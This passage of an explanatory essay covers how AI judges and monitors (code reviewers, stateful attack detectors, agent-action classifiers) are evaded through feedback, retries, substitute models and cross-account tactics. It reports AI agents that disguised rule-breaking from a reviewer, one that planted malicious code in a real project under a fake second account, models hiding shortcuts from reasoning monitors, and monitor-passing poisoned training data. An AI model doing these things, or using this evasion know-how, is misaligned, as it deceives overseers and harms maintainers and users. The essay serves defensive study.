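Withholding explanations hurts honest contributors more than attackers. In an experiment from SWE-Review, a 2026 study of AI code review by Wang, Chen and others that Gong and colleagues cite, coding agents revised 100 patches that a reviewer had correctly rejected. The revisions solved the original problem in 8% of cases when the agents saw only the verdict, and in 21% when they also saw an explanation. Withholding explanations would thus have prevented about three-fifths of the successful repairs, compared with about two-fifths of the successful attacks.

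The two fractions come from different experiments and shouldn't be traded off directly against each other. One hundred patches is a small sample, and a human author who knows the project may need less help than a coding agent. But the effect was large in both experiments, because an explanation identifies the behaviour the reviewer objected to. That helps an honest contributor remove the fault and also shows an attacker which part of the fault the reviewer has noticed.

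Other kinds of feedback have the same problem. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a verifier that can give the author of faulty code a diagnosis, a program that generates an input on which the code fails, or both. An honest author can run the failing input after each change to see whether the repair worked, and an attacker can use it the same way to confirm that a revision passes the one test the reviewer is known to have.

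Gong and colleagues suggest withholding explanations only for security-sensitive problems. Most honest contributors would still get explanations, since most objections have nothing to do with security. However, a missing explanation would then reveal that the reviewer had found a security problem. Sending the explanation to a maintainer, who decides what to pass on, would reduce that leak but take up the maintainer's time.

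Coarse feedback also does little to stop an attacker who can make many queries, because it only increases the number of queries the attack needs. One of Feng and colleagues' attacks used only the label the classifier gave each image. Against Blacklight, it succeeded on 98% of small images after an average of about 1,300 queries.

### Judges that change or answer at random

A *moving target defence* keeps changing the model that gives the verdict, so what an attacker learned from one answer may not apply to the next. Some versions pick among several models for each query, so the same file can get different verdicts. Others give a file the same verdict until a set condition is met, such as a certain number of queries, and then replace their models.

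*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested several moving target defences on Android and Windows malware. Attackers evaded them at high rates, both by querying them repeatedly and by preparing the malware on substitute models. Rashid and Such could also tell from a defence's responses how it determined its verdicts, and in some cases they recovered its important settings. An attacker who knows that the models rotate can look for a file that fools most of them.

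Rotating judges can help the attacker. Suppose a project has five judges and a harmful submission fools only one of them. If the project picks one judge at random and keeps it for that submission, the attacker has a 20% chance of approval however often they resubmit. If it picks a judge at random for every query, five tries give a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵). A project with several judges should therefore keep the same judge for every round of a pull request, or require all of them to approve.

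Deliberately wrong answers carry a similar risk. An operator could respond to a suspected attack with random verdicts to confuse the attacker, but Feng and colleagues point out that a random verdict may be the one the attacker wanted. This defence makes sense only if a "benign" verdict triggers no automatic action.

### How stateful detection links queries

An attacker searching for a weakness usually sends many similar queries. Stateful detection, which Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), looks for this pattern in a classifier's query history. Their detector turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. It then measures the average distance from a new query to the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account, and bans the account if that distance is below a threshold.

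*Blacklight* (2020) criticised two features of this design. The detector cleared its history after each detection, so it caught only a small share of the queries in a long attack, and an attacker could continue by switching accounts. Blacklight keeps one history for all accounts, so switching doesn't help. It rounds off the values of an image's pixels, computes fingerprints for many overlapping segments, and rejects a query if too many of its fingerprints match those of an earlier one. Small changes to an image leave most of its fingerprints intact, so slightly altered copies still match.

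The detector Blacklight stopped every standard attack in its creators' tests, and Feng and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the tests. Simple disguises, such as slightly rotating each image, rarely helped the attacker. Feng and colleagues then tried attacks that adapted to the detector by using its rejections to learn which images it would flag as similar. They tested these attacks against Blacklight and two other detectors, and for every combination of detector and dataset, at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time.

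The extra queries would have cost the attacker from under $1 to about $18 at commercial prices. Making Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold increased false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images, and all six adapted attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Combining two detectors left success rates between 63% and 95%.

Only one small test involved text. Blacklight cut the success rate of an attack that swaps words in film reviews from 100% to zero, and an adapted attack raised it to 78%. But the adapted attack changed a fifth of the words on average, which may be enough to change a review's meaning. An attacker who must preserve a precise message or a working exploit has less room to make each query look new.

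### Newer detectors and what they leave open

Later detectors use more than similarity. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) protects malware classifiers by combining several signs of an attack, including how unusual a file's features are. Attackers who saw only the verdict evaded three earlier kinds of stateful defence more than 60% of the time in most cases. Against MalProtect, their evasion rate peaked at about 18%, and the system detected attacks after two to seven queries. Similarity was one of the less useful signs, because malware authors often replace whole features rather than make many tiny changes.

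Rashid and Such also tested an attacker who knew exactly how MalProtect worked, and this attacker did not do significantly better. This is stronger evidence for the defence than a test using attacks designed for something else. However, Rashid and Such designed both the defence and the attack, and the attack changed lists of program features rather than working programs.

Ordinary queries can also be similar enough to cause false alarms. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight, which detects attacks by looking for similar queries, on 100 sequences of ordinary security-camera images for each of two classifiers. It flagged all 100 for the first classifier and 96 for the second. When they tuned it to avoid these false alarms, it detected only 53 of 100 attacks on the first and 41 of 100 on the second.

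After finding groups of similar queries, their own detector also tests whether the classifier's scores for those queries depend on one another over time. The scores do in an attack, because the attacker uses each answer to choose the next query, but not in a sequence of camera images. The detector caught all 100 attacks for each classifier and flagged none of the camera sequences.

Feng and colleagues' adaptive attack failed to beat this detector's first stage within 50,000 queries. Comparable attacks needed 20,000 to 35,000 queries without a defence, so the test shows that an attack needs more queries against the detector, but not that it is impossible. Lee and colleagues argue that evading the detector would require distorting the image too much for the attack to be useful, but they did not design an attack specifically against the detector.

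These results don't carry over well to AI code review, for two reasons. First, Lee and colleagues' detector needs at least 15 similar queries before it can run its second check, and it took 20 to 45 on average to identify an attack. But Gong and colleagues' successful attacks on the Sonnet 5 reviewer took an average of 2.3 reviews. Second, that check detects queries that depend on the last answer. This distinguishes an attacker from a camera, but it would also flag honest contributors, who revise their code in light of the last answer too.

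### Linking text across accounts

Language models can link submissions by meaning, even if the wording differs. Most of this research concerns people who misuse an AI assistant by dividing a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of a set of dangerous questions when asked directly, but about half when the attacker divided them up. They tested defences that examine each user's history, and noted that an attacker may get around these by changing accounts.

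A follow-up paper, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that links activity across accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then groups the request with earlier ones that have a similar meaning, whoever sent them. When a group accumulates enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

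The table compares this with the ordinary monitor, which sees one conversation at a time. The tests used simulated traffic.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
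| 100 | Linked across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking helps at both ratios, but both monitors catch fewer attacks when there is more harmless traffic. On a real service, harmful conversations would probably be much rarer than one in a hundred. A 1.47% refusal rate would mean 14,700 wrong refusals per million harmless conversations, so a flag is better suited to starting an investigation than to blocking a user.

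Brown and colleagues also had six people with full knowledge of how the system worked attack it for two months. The attackers used 1,159 user identities and made more than 100,000 attacks. Some found ways to make related requests look unrelated, which delayed detection, and Brown and colleagues revised the system in response. Others planted fake approvals and fake monitor results for the second model to read, which is a small test of verdict-laundering aimed at an AI. The system caught 82% of those sessions.

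### Private copies of the judge

None of these limits applies to an attacker who can run the judge privately, as in the experiments by Wu and Nita-Rotaru. Anyone can do this when the judge is an *open-weight model*, one whose files are free to download. An attacker can also buy a commercial security product and test malware against it, as in the lab that Sophos found.

Hosted reviewers are a partial exception. An attacker can set up a private project and have the same commercial service review it. The target project's maintainers don't see these queries, but the company running the model receives all of them, so it is better placed than any one project's maintainers to notice someone revising the same vulnerable code many times.

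An attacker who doesn't have access to the same judge may use a substitute. Rashid and Such built substitutes for malware classifiers by sending the real one 100 or fewer files and training new models on its verdicts. Malware that fooled the substitutes also evaded the real classifiers at high rates. In some cases these substitutes worked better than ones trained on the real classifier's own training data, since they copied its behaviour, including its mistakes. A cap of five queries per account would slow this copying, but an attacker with 20 accounts could still collect 100 verdicts.

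An attack that works on the substitute is more likely to work on the real judge if the two are similar. The short texts that Li and colleagues found on unrelated models fooled Omni-Judge about a third of the time. Even an identical copy is not a perfect guide, since Claude Code and CodeRabbit sometimes rejected requests they had already approved.

Even a rate of one in three would make a strict cap ineffective. If an attacker privately prepares five different submissions using a substitute judge, and each has an independent one-in-three chance with the real judge, at least one will pass 87% of the time. That figure is too high because the chances aren't independent, and a difference between the judges that stops one submission will often stop the others. But AI judges tend to share errors, which makes a substitute more useful than the differences between companies and models might suggest.

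Researchers still largely haven't measured whether attacks that fool one AI code reviewer also fool reviewers built on other models. ALIBI's low success rate against newer reviewers doesn't show whether attacks transfer, because Gong and colleagues' attacker wrote new comments for each reviewer instead of reusing ones that had fooled the original detectors.

An operator can make an attacker's copy of the reviewer less faithful by giving the real reviewer private instructions or tests. Private instructions help a little, although an attacker may infer their effect from the verdicts. Private tests help more. If a project runs unpublished exploits against every change, a submission that fools the copy may still fail those tests, and the attacker can only find out by submitting it. Open-source projects usually publish their tests, so they would have to keep some security tests private.

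### When rejected attempts help the defender

Every query to the real judge also gives its operator information. A rejected submission shows what someone tried to get approved, and a series of them shows what they were looking for. In Brown and colleagues' two-month exercise, the attackers reused variants of the same attack under different identities, and the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity from other sessions built up. The monitor was designed to catch tasks split into parts, but it also caught ordinary repeated attacks.

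A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Take the attacker from the invented example, whose submissions each have a 2% chance of approval, and give them unlimited accounts. Without any inspection they will eventually succeed. Now suppose the operator has a person inspect one in ten rejected submissions, and that an inspection always exposes the attack and leads to the closure of every linked account. The attacker's chance of getting an approval before being caught is

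0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1)

or about 17%. For the invented judge in the first section, with its threshold at 70, this would mean inspecting about 12 of the 116 rejections in every 10,000 submissions.

Sharing the evidence matters as much as collecting it. If the attacker can go to five such operators and each acts only on its own inspections, an attacker caught by one can still try the others, and the chance of at least one approval rises from 17% to about 60%. If the first operator to find the attack warns the other four and they can recognise the attacker, the chance stays at 17%.

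In practice, inspections would miss some attacks, and attackers would try to hide the links between their accounts or flood the operator with harmless submissions that look suspicious. The operator would also need to keep records long enough to connect attempts made weeks apart, which would add to the privacy problems of logging rejected drafts.

An attacker who prepares a submission on a private copy of the judge avoids nearly all limits on queries and feedback. Very strict limits on the real judge could therefore encourage attackers to practise on a copy instead. An operator may do better to allow several queries, watch what happens after a rejection, and withhold binding approval until the submission passes a test that the attacker couldn't rehearse.

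## When the AI under oversight is the one seeking approval

An AI coding agent needs permission for actions such as running a command, deleting a file or sending data to an outside service, as well as for the code it writes. In some tools, a second model now decides whether to allow these actions. The agent is then a submitter, much like a contributor with a pull request, except that it usually isn't trying to deceive anyone and needs verdicts far more often.

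### How a second model checks an agent's actions

By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that hands these decisions to a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some actions, such as reading files or editing code inside the project, run without a check. The classifier decides whether to allow the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

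Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the exact commands the agent wants to run. Auto mode removes the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier, and the output of earlier commands, so instructions planted in a web page can't reach it. Hiding the text around a pull request protects a code reviewer in the same way but may also hide useful information. Auto mode seems to lose little useful information, because the classifier missed more agents that overstepped when Anthropic put the explanations and output back. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

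The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside.

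| Classifier | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach allowed | Synthetic data theft allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only lift a block, so it removes false alarms and adds misses. The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, which is consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Sonnet 4.6 is also no longer a current model.

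In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not clearly permit an agent to overwrite the project's history. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one, though nobody had set out to mislead it.

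A similar problem arises when an agent delegates work to a second agent. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so whatever it does looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task at the handoff, when the classifier can still determine whether the user asked for it.

Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a similar check in Cursor, another coding tool. Cursor's reviewer can open files in the project, because a command that runs a script may be harmless or dangerous depending on the script's contents. The reviewer therefore has more evidence than Anthropic's classifier, but the agent may have written some of it, including comments.

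The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many blocks were mistaken or how many dangerous actions got through, so the low figures are evidence that the reviewer is convenient but don't show whether it is safe.

### Retries after a denial

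Both systems return a reason to the agent when they block an action. The agent can then choose a safer one without involving the user, and a false alarm leads to one retry instead of ending the session. Auto mode also includes an instruction not to look for a way around the block.

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up old branches (separate lines of work in a project), and the judge won't let the agent delete the ones that colleagues share. One agent then deletes only the copies on the user's computer. Another rewrites the command, and the judge fails to notice that it still deletes the shared branches. In both cases the log contains a denial, a change and an approval.

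The agents may not differ in intent either, since the second could sincerely believe that its new command is harmless. An overseer has to examine what the approved action would do to tell the cases apart, as Gong and colleagues did by running an exploit on approved code. Neither Anthropic nor Cursor reports how often an action approved after a denial is still dangerous.

Auto mode limits retries by stopping the agent after three denials in a row or 20 in total and asking the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the process. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of approval, based on the published error rates, the chance of at least one approval would be about 43% in three attempts and 98% in 20. These figures are probably too high, because the classifier would refuse some actions every time. Still, the limit of 20 is a better safeguard against an agent that is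 stuck than against one that keeps trying to get a dangerous action approved.

The limits interfere little with a well-behaved agent. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would receive 20 mistaken denials only after about 5,000 checked actions. Three in a row would almost never happen if the errors were independent, but an agent that retries the same harmless task may well be wrongly denied again for the same reason.

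Retrying is more likely to work when the reviewer is inconsistent. Gomes and McPeak ran test cases repeatedly to find what they call "flapping", where the reviewer might allow the same case six times and block it four times. An agent that submitted such an action three times unchanged would get at least one approval about 94% of the time. Cursor treated flapping as a sign of unclear instructions and tightened them.

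Agents sometimes retry in the hope of getting lucky. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to correct faults in small models, such as a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Another copy of Opus 4.8 had to approve each method's code before the agent could use it. Each approval covered only that exact code, and the scoring program rejected any code without an approval. The reviewer's rules included a ban on using test data.

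Afterwards, a search of the agents' records, including their written reasoning, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method to get a better score by chance, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, the agent had tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a plan that broke the rules. One of the reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the eight disguised methods did.

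That is a low rate of cheating, though the leaderboard doesn't show how many disguised methods the reviewer approved, since a method could pass review and then score badly. Opus 4.8 also made the final decision on each suspected case, so the count leaves out any cheating the model didn't recognise. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### An agent that vouched for its own pull request

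The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found much more persistent behaviour in July 2026. It had asked agents to find protected data in a simulated computer network. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave them internet access and switched off the classifiers their developers normally use to block misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, one agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

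The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) recounts the next 34 hours. The agent opened a pull request that combined the malicious code with a working bug fix. It hoped the code would eventually reach a machine in the exercise, although the project had no connection with the exercise. When people objected, it replaced the malicious part, using three versions in all. It denied a public warning that the code was malicious and rewrote the record of its changes. It also set up a second account, posing as a user of the software who claimed to have checked the code and found it harmless, and then thanked that account from the first one.

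People, not an AI judge, stopped the attack. A member of the public became suspicious of the code, opened it in an isolated environment and warned others, and the project's maintainer refused to merge it. AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions had caused real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The agent revised its submission after each objection, as the attackers did in the code-review experiments, and used a second account to supply a fake independent verdict. But people raised the objections, so the case doesn't show an AI judge's verdicts guiding an attack. It also isn't evidence that an AI judge would have missed the malicious code, because the developers' classifiers were not running.

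AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Seventeen of these actions came from Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of that model's 43. The runs influenced one another, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, so this 21% rate should not be read as the chance per run. AISI also set up the task wrongly in some runs, which led the agent to believe it had no permitted solution. This error doesn't fully explain the behavior, since agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

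The project's maintainer saw what looked like two people, but AISI's own systems carried everything the agent did from both accounts. An organisation that runs an agent can therefore link attempts that look unrelated from outside. A code reviewer's operator has a much less complete view of an attacker who practises on a private copy. AISI wasn't monitoring the runs live, however, and its security team noticed unusual network traffic only on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. AISI is now building live monitoring, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

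Reading the agent's reasoning might not have settled the matter. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

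A judge that reads such reasoning may accept the innocent explanation in it without checking. Auto mode's classifier can't make that mistake because it never sees the reasoning, but it would also miss a harmful plan that an agent had written down and not yet acted on. Anthropic considers the two kinds of monitoring complementary for this reason.

### Training a model against a judge

A model can also learn to get past a judge without anyone, including the model itself, intending it. In a common kind of training, a model answers many questions, a judge scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each scored answer is in effect a query to the judge. If the judge wrongly approves some kind of bad answer, the model learns to give that kind more often.

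A simplified example with invented numbers shows how fast this can happen. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to hard problems use a shortcut that looks like a solution but isn't one, and the rest are real attempts. The judge approves 90% of the shortcuts but, because the problems are hard, only 60% of the real attempts. After each round, the developers train the model to reproduce the mix of answers that the judge approved, so the ratio of shortcuts to real attempts grows by a factor of 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6). Even though the judge's error rates never change, shortcuts make up about 37% of the answers after ten rounds and 97% after 20.

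The developer can improve the judge, as Li and colleagues did when they retrained a mathematics grader, or check a sample of approved answers by another method. It cannot cap queries to the judge, because it needs the model to make huge numbers of them.

*CoT Monitoring*, earlier work from OpenAI, reports that the older model GPT-4o was very effective at catching a more advanced model's shortcuts by reading the reasoning that model wrote before answering. But if a developer penalises the advanced model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer.

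*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, according to a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If that figure and the shares of mentioned and unmentioned shortcuts count the same shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop measures how often the reasoning used words associated with shortcuts, so anyone who relied on it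 as a safety measure would have been badly misled.

This was a small run and not part of any model Google released. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A model may learn to leave things out of its reasoning even when the judge never sees that reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments in which researchers penalised a model for mentioning a kind of cheating, but only in its final output. The model's reasoning stopped mentioning the cheating too. The researchers suspect the same would happen in more realistic training, but their experiments used toy tasks.

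Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that these accidents make it harder to know how well behaved current models are, because misleading reasoning can make deliberate misconduct look unintentional. Later models that learn from this reasoning may partly inherit the problem. Redwood also points out that Anthropic's safety claims did not rely much on its models' reasoning, which limits the damage to those claims. More generally, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that let one model monitor another are weakening.

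Developers also use judges to screen training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested such a screen at Anthropic. They had Claude write data meant to teach a small research model to misbehave, and let Claude practise against a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses. Given enough attempts, Claude produced data that passed the monitor and still made the research model misbehave.

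The researchers made the test deliberately one-sided. Claude was following instructions and could practise on the judge, and the monitor is only one of several defences that Anthropic uses. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a benign verdict on training data can be wrong when the data's author has had many tries, but it gives little evidence that a model would attempt this unprompted. Balcells Obeso and colleagues suggest using the data to improve future monitors. This may not prevent new attacks, since a new search still found texts that fooled the mathematics graders after they were retrained.

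### Whether people or models should decide

One argument for AI reviewers is that a person who has approved dozens of harmless commands may stop reading them, while a model checks the last request of the day as thoroughly as the first. Anthropic notes that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

That figure is weaker evidence of inattention than it may seem. If fewer than 7% of the proposed actions are unacceptable, a careful user would also accept at least 93%. Users refuse a larger share of prompts than Cursor's reviewer blocks, although the two figures cover different actions and people may refuse for reasons other than danger. A better measure would be how often users accept a dangerous action, which Anthropic doesn't report.

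Whether a 17% miss rate is good depends on what the classifier replaces. Auto mode is a large improvement for users who have turned all prompts off or who approve everything without reading, because they would otherwise miss every dangerous action. Anthropic accepts that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews each action carefully, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of critical systems.

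The main argument against AI reviewers is that they may share the agent's errors, as judges on a panel often do. Anthropic's results are weak evidence of this. The classifier missed 17% of the real cases of overreach but only 5.7% of the synthetic data thefts, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Every real case was an action proposed by a Claude agent, often because it read too much into the user's request. The classifier, another Claude model, usually missed such cases because it misread the request in the same way. But sending private data to a stranger may simply be easier to recognise as wrong than exceeding a vague request, so the comparison doesn't establish that the models' similarity caused the misses.

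A reviewer built on another company's model would share fewer of the agent's errors, but would still share many. People are more likely to make different mistakes from the agent's, and in the AISI incident they caught what they needed to. One success is little evidence of how often they would do so, particularly because the agent's changing story and the public argument gave them reasons for suspicion that a maintainer wouldn't have when receiving a tidy pull request with a plausible bug fix.

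Both tools combine AI and human review, since they still refer some decisions to the user. If an AI reviewer handles the routine requests, the user sees fewer prompts and may read each one more carefully. This is plausible, and Gomes and McPeak give fatigue as a reason for building Cursor's reviewer, but neither company has published a test of whether users do pay more attention. Users could also pay less attention if they assume that an AI reviewer has already caught anything dangerous.
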